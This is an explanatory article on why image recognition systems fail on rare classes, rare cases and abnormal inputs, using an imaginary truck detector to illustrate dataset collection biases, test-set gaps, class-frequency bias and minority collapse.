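# Training-data gaps and the failure of vision systems on rare and abnormal inputs

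## Typical, rare and abnormal inputs

Present-day image recognition systems learn to name what a picture shows from large collections of photographs, most of which show things as they usually are. A truck in such a collection generally stands upright on a road, in daylight, with all its wheels. A system trained on these pictures can name nearly every ordinary truck and still fail on one that lies on its roof. Researchers who study this weakness as long-tailed recognition count the examples in each category, while those who study it as subpopulation shift compare the mix of pictures in training with the mix the system is later used on. A smaller literature, with roots in the psychology of categories, concerns what makes a picture look strange.

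### Learning from an average

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each category, or class, on a fixed list. It learns from pictures paired with their correct labels. *Introduction to Learning*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, gives the example of a guitarfish photograph for which the classifier assigns a probability of about 40% to the right class. The penalty, or loss, for that picture is −log 0.4, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If the probability were 100%, the loss would be zero. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower the average loss over all the training pictures, which is called empirical risk minimisation. Training uses this loss instead of the number of wrong answers because minimising that number directly is computationally intractable.

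A classifier answers with the class to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A classifier can be well calibrated over a whole test set but badly calibrated on a small part of it.

Every training picture has the same weight in the average loss, so a kind of picture counts in proportion to how often it turns up. The training distribution is the mix of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The deployment distribution is the mix that the model meets in use. *Mind the GAP* (2024) expresses the relation between the training data and later data as two weighted sums over the same groups of inputs:

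training distribution = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + αₖpₖ

deployment distribution = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + βₖpₖ

Here p₁ describes the pictures inside one group, say upright trucks in daylight. The α's are the groups' shares of the training data and the β's their shares in use; each set adds up to one. The developer does not know the β's at training time. If the model's error rate on each group is e₁, e₂ and so on, its average error in use is

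β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + βₖeₖ.

If 99% of inputs are typical, and a model gets 99% of those right but all the rare ones wrong, its accuracy is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.9801, or about 98%. A model that is right 98.01% of the time on both kinds of input has the same accuracy, so this figure doesn't show that just over half of the first model's errors are on 1% of inputs. Getting all the rare inputs right would add one percentage point, and eliminating the errors on typical inputs would add 0.99, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy has almost no reason to work on the rare inputs first. Accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. If the rare kind of input rises from 1% to 20% of the total, the same model's accuracy falls to 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%.

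In *Mining with Rarity*, a survey of how learning programs handle scarce data, Weiss (2004) already noted that when two classes split 90 to 10, performance on the larger class counts nine times as much towards accuracy as performance on the smaller one. Testers usually address this by scoring the model separately on slices, which are subsets of the test data that share a condition such as snow or partial cover. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, summarise these scores in two ways. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, and adjusted accuracy is the mean across groups, with each group weighted equally. The model with the blind spot scores 0% on worst-group accuracy and 49.5% on adjusted accuracy, while the model that is equally accurate on every group scores 98.01% on both. These measures require someone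 to name the groups and collect test images for each, so failures on a kind of input that nobody thought to include do not lower either score.

### Three gaps in a truck detector

A distribution gap is a kind of input that is much rarer in the training distribution than in deployment, or absent from training. An imaginary truck detector, which finds trucks in roadside pictures and names their type, can have every form of gap. Its developer has 20,000 labelled pictures, including 9,000 of box trucks and only 15 of mobile cranes. The mobile crane is a rare class, meaning a category with few training examples. Six of the box trucks lie on their sides. The overturned box truck is a rare case, meaning an uncommon kind of example within a common class. No picture shows a truck buried in snow up to the windscreen, so that kind of input is absent from training.

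Weiss's survey distinguishes rare classes from rare cases. Its example of a rare class is the oil slick, which appeared in 41 of the 937 satellite images in one dataset. A rare case is a small but meaningful subset of the data, such as the blood-test results that go with a rare form of cancer when the task is to detect cancer in general. In Weiss's artificial two-class example, the minority class has five subtypes, four of them rare, and the majority class has one very broad subtype and one rare one. Common classes can therefore contain rare cases, but rare classes tend to contain proportionally more of them, and a very rare class can contain only rare cases.

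Anyone can find a rare class by counting labels, but this doesn't work for rare cases such as the overturned trucks, which are labeled "box truck" like all the others. Weiss observes that rare cases are hard to identify outside artificially generated data, and suggests clustering, which groups examples by similarity without using labels, as one way to look for them.

Much of the current vocabulary describes the gap visible in label counts. A dataset is long-tailed when a few classes, the head, have most of the examples and many classes, the tail, have few each. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) measures this imbalance by the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest, and gives a range from 10 to more than 1,000 for real datasets. If box trucks and mobile cranes are the largest and smallest classes in the detector's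 collection, its ratio is 600. A common reporting convention, which *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) follows, puts classes with more than 100 training images in the head, those with 20 to 100 in a middle band, and those with fewer than 20 in the tail. Under this convention, the mobile crane is a tail class and the overturned box truck belongs to a head class.

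Giving every class the same number of pictures would not remove the second kind of rarity. In *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022) equalised the classes in a collection of everyday photographs and found that the attributes inside each class were still long-tailed. Attributes here are everything that varies within a class, including colour, texture, posture, lighting and surroundings. They argue that nobody can balance attributes fully, because the combinations are innumerable. Even a crude scheme for trucks with five kinds of light, ten viewing angles, eight surface conditions and six settings yields 2,400 combinations for every truck type. Most datasets also do not record attributes, so for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Tang and colleagues had to cluster the pictures in each class and use the clusters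 as stand-ins for attributes.

Their formula shows where each gap sits. They divide a picture into core features, which make the object what it is, and attributes. Up to notation, the probability of a class given a picture is then a product of three factors:

P(class | core, attributes) = [P(core | class) / P(core)] × [P(attributes | class, core) / P(attributes | core)] × P(class)

A rare class has a low value of P(class), the last factor. A rare case lowers the middle factor instead, as when a truck lies on its side, which is an unusual attribute among pictures with the core features of a truck. For the snowbound truck, the numerator of the middle factor is zero in the training data. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same decomposition and calls the three situations class imbalance, attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation. It describes the last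 as harder, since a classifier can succeed on an attribute absent from its training data only by relying on the core features. It adds a fourth type, spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with a class in training but not afterwards. Tang and colleagues give the example of the tractor, which is so often photographed in a field that a classifier may label a harvester in a field "tractor".

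Rarity can mean a small share or a small count. Weiss asks whether a class that makes up 1% of a dataset is still rare when the dataset has ten million entries instead of a thousand, and concludes that low counts and low shares both cause trouble. The datasets that Yang and colleagues compiled show how much the two measures can differ. The smallest group in CelebA, a set of face photographs, has 1,387 training pictures, or 0.9% of the total. The smallest group in Waterbirds, which places birds against land or water backgrounds, has only 56, although its share is larger at 1.2%. In NICO++, a benchmark with 60 classes, the smallest group has no training pictures, so even a public benchmark can lack examples of a case, as with the snowbound truck.

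Vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, can perform zero-shot classification, which means labelling pictures from class names alone, with no training examples for the task. But they still have a training distribution, the images and text that their developers collected, and snowbound trucks may be plentiful, scarce or missing in it.

### What makes a picture abnormal

An abnormal input is an image that departs strongly from how its class usually looks, in shape, parts, pose, surface or setting. An overturned truck, for example, is abnormal as well as rare. *Toward a Taxonomy and Computational Models of Abnormalities in Images* (Saleh, Elgammal and colleagues, 2015) is the fullest attempt to classify these departures, and it bases its categories on human judgements. Saleh and colleagues collected 1,001 abnormal images from three earlier datasets and from web searches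 for phrases such as "strange street". Four people looked at separate sets of these images and explained in their own words what was odd. Their answers were condensed into 21 reasons. Sixty online workers then marked which reasons applied to each image, and six of them judged each one and could choose several reasons.

The researchers averaged the answers for each image into a list of 21 numbers, then used a clustering program to group images with similar lists. Three large clusters emerged, and they persisted when the researchers changed the clustering settings. In one cluster the object is odd, in another its surroundings are odd, and in the third the combination of the two is odd.

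| Category | Reasons in the study | A truck that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Object-centric (odd object) | 15 reasons, among them missing, misplaced or unexpected parts and strange shape, colour, texture or material | A truck without wheels |
| Scene-centric (odd setting) | A strange event; a strange scene | A truck in a street that has turned into a river |
| Context-centric (odd combination) | Unusual size, location or pose of the object; a weird pairing of object and scene | A truck on its roof; a truck on top of a house |

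The overturned truck belongs in the last row because people's answers grouped unusual pose with unusual location and size. The boundary is blurry, since "body posture" is among the object-centric reasons even though a layperson might call it a kind of pose.

The taxonomy covers what people find strange in pictures already selected as strange, and its makers concede that it may not be universal. An earlier collection, which they added to their own, was selected in a similar way. For *Object-Centric Anomaly Detection by Attribute-Based Reasoning*, Saleh, Farhadi and Elgammal (2013) searched the web for class names combined with words such as "weird" and "unusual", and kept only six classes for which they could find at least 100 images. When people attributed the strangeness of those images to the object itself, they named shape most often, followed by texture or material, then pose and colour.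 Pictures labelled "weird" online probably include more custom-built cars than muddy or half-hidden ones. The taxonomy's 21 reasons include no separate entry for fire damage or partial cover, though "weird texture" or "object is not complete" would apply to some instances.

No sharp line divides normal images from abnormal ones. In *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification*, Saleh, Elgammal and Feldman (2016) call typicality "a graded concept" and equate it with likelihood, the probability of an image given its class. Robins are highly typical birds, while penguins and ostriches are highly atypical. A truck leaning five degrees on a soft verge looks ordinary and one leaning 90 degrees does not, but no particular angle marks the change. Any count of abnormal images, including the 1,001, therefore depends on where the person counting set the threshold.

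The same paper distinguishes atypical images from borderline ones. A borderline truck resembles something else, such as a bus. An atypical truck may look very different from the average truck without resembling any other class on the list, because only some of the ways an object can be unusual make it look like another class. The classifiers that the researchers tested did much worse on abnormal images than on ordinary ones, even though people could still name the objects.

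### Where rare and abnormal part ways

The 2013 study by Saleh and colleagues ties abnormality to rarity. It scores the surprise of an attribute as −log P(attribute | class), so wings on a car score far higher than wheels. If one truck in a thousand lies on its side, that attribute scores about 10 bits (in base 2), while an upright stance scores almost nothing.

The researchers also weighted each surprise by how relevant the attribute is to the class, treating an attribute as relevant when its values vary little among normal members. Trucks hardly vary in stance, so an overturned truck stands out. Their paint varies a great deal, so nobody finds an exact shade of turquoise abnormal, even though it may be as rare as an overturned truck.

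Psychologists had reached a compatible result much earlier. *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) compared possible reasons why people judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. People tended to find something more typical if they thought they often encountered it as a member of the category, if it was close to an ideal that the category serves, or, in ordinary categories, if it resembled the average member. How much each factor mattered could change with context.

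Rarity, as Weiss stresses, exists only relative to some distribution, whereas abnormality depends on how a class usually looks. A clean side view of a mobile crane is a rare input for the truck detector but a normal picture of a mobile crane. A camera at a firm that recovers crashed vehicles records overturned trucks every day, so they are common there but still abnormal. In the detector's training set, they are both rare and abnormal.

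The difference affects how a developer would look for gaps. Counting labels finds the mobile crane but misses the overturned box truck, because the truck belongs to a class of 9,000. The developer could find the overturned truck by searching for strange-looking trucks, but that search would miss the crane.

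## How abnormal cases go missing from image datasets

An overturned truck gets into a training set only if somebody photographs it and puts the picture online, a search returns the picture, and the people who check the labels accept it. An unusual scene may be less likely than an ordinary one to pass each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose one truck scene in 1,000 shows a truck on its side, and such a scene is half as likely as one with an upright truck to pass each of the four steps. Overturned trucks would then appear in about one in 16,000 of the truck pictures in the finished dataset. The halving is only an illustration, and a step can also favor unusual scenes, since people may be more likely to photograph a crash than ordinary traffic. The makers of the best-known datasets have published their actual collection rules.

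### From the scene to the training file

Many image files store the camera settings used to take the picture. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) gathered these settings from 13 widely used datasets. Photographers had left the camera on automatic for 50 to 80% of the images, so most are probably well exposed, and the settings suggest well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes. Only 3.3% of the 1.3 billion images came with complete settings, so the rest could differ. The researchers also photographed everyday objects such as cups and backpacks under hundreds of combinations of settings, and tested 23 classifiers on the pictures. All were less accurate on badly exposed pictures, and dark pictures caused more errors than bright ones. Some of this loss would remain with any training data, because a nearly black picture contains less information.

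People also choose the angle from which they photograph an object. For *OOWL500* (2021), a drone hovered around objects and photographed them from controlled angles, with some camera shake. Tests based on this work showed that ImageNet is biased towards certain viewing angles and professional-looking photographs.

Much of what people photograph never reaches a public website. A firm that recovers crashed trucks may send its pictures only to an insurer, and armed forces keep many of theirs secret. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) found in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* that YFCC, a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr, leans towards personal photographs and landscapes. Some collectors also select by popularity or length. *Seeing the Unseen* (2022) notes that the video dataset YouTube-8M includes only videos with at least 1,000 views and a length of 120 to 500 seconds,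 which excludes a 20-second clip of a truck tipping over.

The next step is usually a search by class name. For *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took their classes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that groups nouns by meaning, and sent the synonyms for each class to several search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query. To get more, the team added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidates per class on average. Using more languages and engines widens the range of pictures, but the queries still don't specify objects in unusual conditions. A picture captioned "accident on the ring road" may never come up in a search for "truck". Even ordinary variation can disappear at this step. When Torralba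 and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, searched Google's images for "mug", almost all the mugs had the handle on the right.

Image searches return many wrong pictures, so dataset collectors filter the results. DataComp, a web collection of images with text, used a filter that favours images similar to those in ImageNet. Zeng and colleagues compared three large collections and found that DataComp had the fewest distinct objects per image, and they suggest this filter as a likely reason. Such a filter can pass the older dataset's gaps on to the new one. For example, it may remove a photo of a truck half buried in rubble if nothing in ImageNet resembles it.

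Paid online workers voted on which pictures belonged in each ImageNet class. At least ten people judged each picture in a small sample from every class, and Deng and colleagues used their votes to estimate how likely a picture was to belong to the class after any given pattern of answers. Workers then voted on each remaining picture until it reached a set level of confidence. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but one added vote against lowered this to 85%. For the harder class "Burmese cat", the figures were 83% and 68%. Pictures that divide the workers therefore need more votes and are more likely to be left out of the dataset.

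The instructions, however, encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter, the number of objects or whether objects were partly hidden. A later check of 80 classes found that 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct, but it did not measure how many correct pictures the workers had rejected.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, measured how the level of agreement among workers affects accuracy. They collected new ImageNet test pictures from Flickr, had workers judge them as before, and assembled several test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, existing classifiers scored about two percentage points higher on the pictures selected by the most workers and about 12 points lower on a set with less agreement. Both sets had the same source and classes and were tested on the same classifiers, so the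 strictness of this one filter changed accuracy by about 14 points.

Abnormal cases also go missing because each picture needs a label from a fixed list. In 2009 ImageNet covered 5,247 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun entries, and about 20% of those had very few images, either because the web offered few or because the entry was hard to illustrate ("two-year-old horse"). Such a list has no separate entry for overturned trucks. A dataset also can't include designs that appear after it is collected, such as new types of phone or vehicle. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that most of the classifiers they tested did badly on modern mobile phones because the training pictures show outdated designs.

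### Dataset bias since 2011

Dataset bias is the systematic difference between a dataset and the visual world. Torralba and Efros describe the history of image datasets as a series of reactions to it. COIL-100 showed a hundred household objects on a black background. Corel added natural scenes taken by professional photographers. Caltech-101 instead used less polished pictures from Google, mostly of a single object in the centre. LabelMe added cluttered scenes with many objects, and ImageNet provided many more images. In their view, each new collection had much the same biases in a different form.

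In "Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to identify which dataset a new image came from, a test they called "Name That Dataset". It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance. On cropped images of cars from five datasets, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often covered part of the cars in LabelMe. Datasets that differ this much cannot all match the mix of cars on the road.

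The differences between datasets also affected recognition. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms. The mean score was 53.4% on test images from the same dataset and 27.5% on images from the other five. They estimated that when the test pictures came from the PASCAL dataset, one LabelMe car was only as useful for training as 0.26 of a PASCAL car, so a modest improvement on a detector trained with 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 50,000 from LabelMe.

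They considered whether the algorithms were to blame instead, since people learn to see in limited surroundings and still cope elsewhere. They answered that the data must at least contain the relevant variation. If every "car" in a dataset is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will label a family saloon seen from the side as a car. This argument is persuasive for gaps this wide, but it doesn't settle how much variation a better algorithm could do without, and the methods of 2011 were far weaker than today's.

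The problem persists in larger collections. Zeng and colleagues repeated the game with a modern network and a million training images from each of three web collections, YFCC, DataComp and CC. The network identified the source correctly 82% of the time, against 33% by chance. To reduce clues from compression and image size, they also passed each picture through a program that rebuilds it and blurs such traces. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%. A model given only a one-sentence description of each picture still reached 63.8%, so the collections differ in content as well as file format.

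These experiments compare datasets with one another and do not count rare scenes such as overturned trucks. They make no comparison with the real world because, as Torralba and Efros point out, that would itself require a dataset. They therefore cannot reveal a kind of picture that every dataset lacks.

### How many images a rare case needs

Even a collector with no bias at all would miss rare cases by chance. If a situation occurs in a fraction p of scenes and the collector draws n scenes at random, the probability of getting no example is

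P(no example) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a situation appears in one of every 100,000 images, a random sample of 100,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it and about the same chance of containing exactly one, which is hardly better for training. Cutting the chance of having no examples to 5% takes about 300,000 images. A sample needs ten million images to contain 100 examples on average.

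A large dataset can still lack a rare case of a particular class, because only the pictures of that class can show it. In 2009, ImageNet had 520 vehicle classes with an average of 610 images each, or about 317,000 vehicle pictures in total. If one vehicle in 1,000 is overturned, a random sample of 610 has about a 54% chance (0.999⁶¹⁰) of including no overturned vehicles, so more than half of classes that size would have none.

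Images that combine several unusual conditions are even rarer than images with just one. Suppose snow, darkness and partial cover each occur independently in 10% of scenes. All three then occur together in one scene in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a collector needs 100,000 images to expect 100 examples. If photographers avoid such conditions, so that each appears in only 5% of images, the combination becomes eight times rarer, at one in 8,000. Real conditions are seldom independent. Long winter nights make snow and darkness more likely to coincide on the road, but photographers who stay indoors on those nights make the combination less likely to appear in the dataset.

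### Rare attributes and rare combinations

*Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked for such combinations in 12 public datasets, including ImageNet. It defined 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape, with more than 300 possible values. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, assigned each image one value for every attribute. In every dataset, a few values were common and many were rare.

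The researchers then trained two standard classifiers on each dataset and compared accuracy within classes. Accuracy was generally high and steady on pictures with a common colour or material. It was not reliably lower on those with a rare one, perhaps because an object in an odd colour often has a familiar shape. So the researchers ranked each attribute's values from most to least common, and scored each picture by adding up the ranks of its values across all 20 attributes. Accuracy fell as this score rose.

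This supports the idea that several oddities together do more harm than one, but the score is a rough measure. It adds up how rare each attribute is separately and does not count how often the attributes occur together. If a dataset has many snowy days and many clear nights but no snowy nights, a truck in snow at night could get a low score even though the training data contained nothing like it. CLIP may also mislabel the attributes of the strangest pictures.

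Chen and colleagues did not test whether class size predicts accuracy, but they cite two studies, by Sinha and colleagues (2022) and Ma and colleagues (2023), which found that it does not do so exactly and that some tail classes do better than some head classes. Label counts are therefore an imperfect guide, though not a useless one, to where a model will fail.

It is easier to work out how a missing value might affect a vision system when the set of possible images is small. In *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*, Tsotsos and Luo (2021) imagined a system that sorts LEGO bricks on a conveyor belt. With 6,800 bricks, three resting poses and 72 directions a brick can point, there are 1,468,800 possible views, few enough to photograph them all. Tsotsos and Luo then asked what happens if one value is missing from training.

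It does no harm if a dataset lacks pictures of a brick facing a particular direction, because the developer can rotate the existing pictures. But rotating a flat picture can't supply a missing pose, such as upside down, because it doesn't reveal the underside of the brick. Tsotsos and Luo assumed that the system would cope whenever a similar brick was available, and counted 132 shapes out of about 1,130 with no similar brick. If the system failed only on those shapes, its error rate would be about 12%, while the factory rejects only 18 bricks per million. Tsotsos and Luo assumed these failures rather than measuring them.

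Their argument that a network could not work out yellow from other colours is weaker, because a digital image already represents yellow as strong red plus strong green. Their point about poses does apply to trucks. Rotating a photograph of an upright truck by 90 degrees rotates the road and sky too, and still does not show the chassis.

### Test sets with the same gaps

Developers usually estimate accuracy on a test set split off from the collection before training, so the test set has the same mix of pictures as the training set. The test score therefore weights each kind of picture by its share of the training data (α in the earlier notation), not its share of inputs in use (β). A kind of picture missing from the collection has an α of zero, so the model's errors on it don't affect the test score. For example, a model might be right 99% of the time on every kind of picture in the collection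 and always wrong on a kind that is missing. If the missing kind makes up 5% of inputs in use, the model scores 99% on the test but is right only about 94% of the time in use.

A test set can also contain too few rare cases to reveal a gap. A random test set of 10,000 images has a 90% chance of containing no example of a situation that occurs once in 100,000 scenes. A situation that occurs once in 1,000 scenes would appear about ten times. Even if the model got all ten right, its true error rate on such images could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

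Recht and colleagues showed how closely a score depends on how the test pictures were chosen. They rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, following the original procedures as exactly as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance could not explain this, since random error with 10,000 images is about one point. Years of tuning to the old test pictures probably could not explain it either, because newer models would then have lost more than older ones, and they lost less. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. The new pictures still came from the same sources, so the experiment does not measure accuracy on anything that the original searches never returned.

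Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, trace the problem to how images are sampled. Dataset makers choose the classes and a target number of images for each, then fill these quotas with whatever pictures they can find. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and the usual error margins do not apply to it because they require random selection. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that accuracy on a held-out test set has little statistical foundation, and that testers should instead examine how a model reaches its decisions.

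They allow an exception where one source produces all the inputs, such as the X-ray machines of a single hospital over a year. The truck developer could likewise draw random frames from the roadside cameras that the detector will use. This would remove the bias, but the tester would still need a very large sample. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, the strictest limit that the International Electrotechnical Commission sets for seldom-used safety parts, a tester needs about 30,000 random images with no errors. To show the same for a situation that occurs once in 100,000 frames, the tester would have to search about three billion frames.

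## How training turns too few examples into wrong answers

A classifier trained on a thousand pictures of ordinary trucks and ten of overturned ones may still fail on the next overturned truck. Researchers have described several mechanisms behind such failures, some affecting rare classes and others affecting rare cases within a common class. A remedy for rare classes may not improve the classifier's performance on rare cases, and can even make it worse.

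### Fewer updates from rare pictures

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the training program draws a random handful of pictures, called a batch. It works out which change in the weights would lower the loss on each picture fastest, then applies the average of these changes.

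If the training set has 1,000 ordinary and 10 overturned trucks, the chance that a batch of 64 contains no overturned truck is

(1000/1010)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

In about half the steps, then, nothing in the batch pushes the network towards recognising overturned trucks. Most of the other batches contain exactly one, and the program averages its effect with those of 63 ordinary trucks. In their survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2021) give this kind of sampling as a reason networks favour common classes. In Places-LT, a standard collection of scene photographs, the largest class has 996 times as many pictures as the smallest, so its pictures appear in training 996 times as often.

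The size of each picture's contribution also changes during training. With the logarithmic loss, a picture pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network currently gives that class. Once p reaches 99% for the 1,000 pictures of ordinary trucks, each pushes with a strength of 0.01, for a total of 10. If p is still 10% for the ten pictures of overturned trucks, each pushes with a strength of 0.9, for a total of 9. The overturned trucks then supply almost half of the total push, though they make up only about 1% of the pictures.

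Rarity therefore mostly delays learning rather than preventing it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks first learned simple patterns shared by many examples and only later fitted those peculiar to a few. A developer who stops training early may end it before the network learns these rarer patterns. A network trained to the end usually gets almost all its training pictures right, including the ten overturned trucks, and then makes its errors on new pictures.

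A recent experiment suggests that training on class-balanced batches helps even when the loss already corrects for class frequency. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks with such a loss, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on batches with equal numbers of pictures per class. Accuracy on the classes with the fewest training images rose by 5 to 10 percentage points on four long-tailed datasets. Part of this gain may come from correcting for class frequency twice, in the loss and in the batches, which tilts the answers towards rare classes. On one of the datasets, ImageNet-LT, there was a trade-off between accuracy on rare classes and overall accuracy.

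### The tilt towards common classes

Minimising the average loss pushes a network's answers towards the true share of each class among training pictures that look alike. By Bayes' rule, this share depends on two quantities:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

Here x is the picture and y the class. The term p(x | y) measures how well the picture fits the class, and p(y) is the share of the training data that belongs to the class. Suppose a common class makes up 99% of the data and a rare class 1%, and a picture fits the rare class 20 times better. The probability of the rare class is then

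(20 × 0.01) / (20 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.17.

If the two classes were equally common, the same picture would get a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. When the common class outnumbers the rare one 99 to 1, a picture has to fit the rare class more than 99 times better before the network assigns it that label. Box trucks outnumber mobile cranes 600 to 1 in the imaginary truck detector's collection, so a picture must fit "mobile crane" more than 600 times better than "box truck" to be labeled a crane.

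This tilt is correct as long as the mix of inputs stays the same. About 83% of the training pictures that look like the one in the example belong to the common class, so the common class is the best guess. But at a site where the two classes are equally common, 95% of such pictures show the rare class, and the network still chooses the common one.

Weiss's survey reports an early measurement of the effect. On average across 26 datasets, rules that predicted the smaller class were wrong two to three times as often as rules that predicted the larger one, and the classifiers were also much less likely to predict the smaller class. When the classes were extremely uneven, many practitioners found that their programs produced no rules for the rare class. Terven and colleagues describe the same pattern in neural networks, whose answers, and often confidence, follow the class frequencies in the training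 data. Developers know these frequencies, so they can correct for the bias with simple arithmetic.

### Rare cases inside a common class

The tilt toward common classes does not explain why a detector fails on an overturned box truck. Box trucks make up 9,000 of the detector's 20,000 training pictures, so p(y) is 0.45 and the tilt favours the right answer. Correcting for class frequency would lower the "box truck" score and could make this failure more likely.

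The trouble lies in the other term, p(x | y), which a network has to learn from pictures. For a class made up of several cases, it is a weighted sum:

p(x | box truck) = Σ p(case | box truck) × p(x | case, box truck)

Only six of the 9,000 box trucks lie on their sides, so this case has a weight of less than 0.1%. Suppose the collection also has 60 pictures of roadside sheds that look much like a truck on its side. Only 6 of the 66 pictures with this look, or 9%, show a truck. A classifier that relies on the look alone will output "no truck", even though box trucks are the largest class, because its output depends on the share of trucks among similar pictures, not on the size of the class. Six pictures are also too few to show how overturned trucks look from other angles, in other light or with other damage.

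Before neural networks became standard, researchers studied this problem in classifiers made of explicit rules. Weiss's survey uses the term "small disjunct" for a part of a learned classifier, such as one rule, that covers few training examples. Rare cases tend to produce small disjuncts. In the study that the survey describes as the most thorough, which used 30 real datasets, the smaller disjuncts produced the vast majority of errors.

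Too few examples lead to wrong answers partly because a program can't tell a genuine rare case from a coincidence. With two equally common classes, a rule must cover at least seven training examples to be statistically significant at the 99% level. The probability that all seven would have the label the rule predicts by chance is 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%. For six examples, it is 1.6%, so a rule based on the six overturned trucks would just miss the threshold. A program that discards insignificant rules would lose the overturned trucks, but keeping those rules would also preserve some that merely fit mislabelled pictures. When researchers removed all small disjuncts (rules that cover few training examples), the overall error rate rose.

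Labelling mistakes also do more harm to rare cases than to common ones. In an artificial example in Weiss's survey, two wrong labels are enough to stop a program from learning a rare case, while four make no difference to a common one. Many learning programs choose the most general rule that fits their examples. This works well for large groups, but from six overturned trucks, such a program might derive a rule as broad as "a large flat shape close to the ground", which would also apply to sheds.

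### Rare classes that merge

The layers of a neural network turn a picture into a list of numbers called its features. The last layer has a list of the same length for each class. Both lists can be treated as vectors, or arrows, and a class scores higher when its vector points more closely in the same direction as the picture's features.

In networks trained for a long time on equally large classes, these vectors settle into a pattern called neural collapse. All training pictures of a class end up with nearly the same features, and the class's vector points towards their average. The class averages spread out as far as possible, with the same angle between any two. For K classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

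In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) studied training in which some classes have many pictures each and the others have few. They modelled only the network's last layer and treated the features of each training picture as numbers that training could set freely, within a limit on their overall size. As the ratio between the large and small class sizes grows, the angles between the last layer's vectors for the rare classes shrink, and above a certain ratio these vectors become identical. The network then gives all rare classes the same probability whatever the picture shows, so it could not tell a mobile crane from any other rare truck. Fang and colleagues named this effect minority collapse. It happens because the common classes dominate the average loss, and spreading out their vectors lowers that loss more than separating the rare ones.

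They then found the same effect in real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which have ten classes each. In one network design, however, the rare classes merged completely only at extreme ratios. With seven common classes in CIFAR-10, this took a ratio of 5,000 to 1, which left one picture in each rare class. Even at lower ratios, the vectors of the rare classes were closer together than those of the common ones.

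In another experiment, closer to a developer's situation, they gave each rare class five or six pictures and increased only the number of pictures in each common class, from the same number to 1,000 times as many. Accuracy on the rare classes fell, although they had lost no pictures. On FashionMNIST at 1,000 to 1, it ranged from about 6% to 34%, depending on the network and the number of rare classes, while overall accuracy was 40% to 69%. Collecting more pictures of common classes can therefore make a network worse at recognizing rare ones. The experiment does not show how much of the drop came from merging, because the networks also mistook many rare-class pictures for common classes, as expected from the tilt.

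Later work made the theory more precise. Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, derived the exact ratio at which rare classes merge in this kind of model. They also proved that the effect of a fixed ratio fades as all the classes grow, so 100,000 pictures against 1,000 should distort the vectors less than 1,000 against 10. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives the number of training samples at which a class becomes indistinguishable from others when features cannot be negative. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that rare classes must also merge in contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples with one another, when one class is common enough and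 all the others are equally rare.

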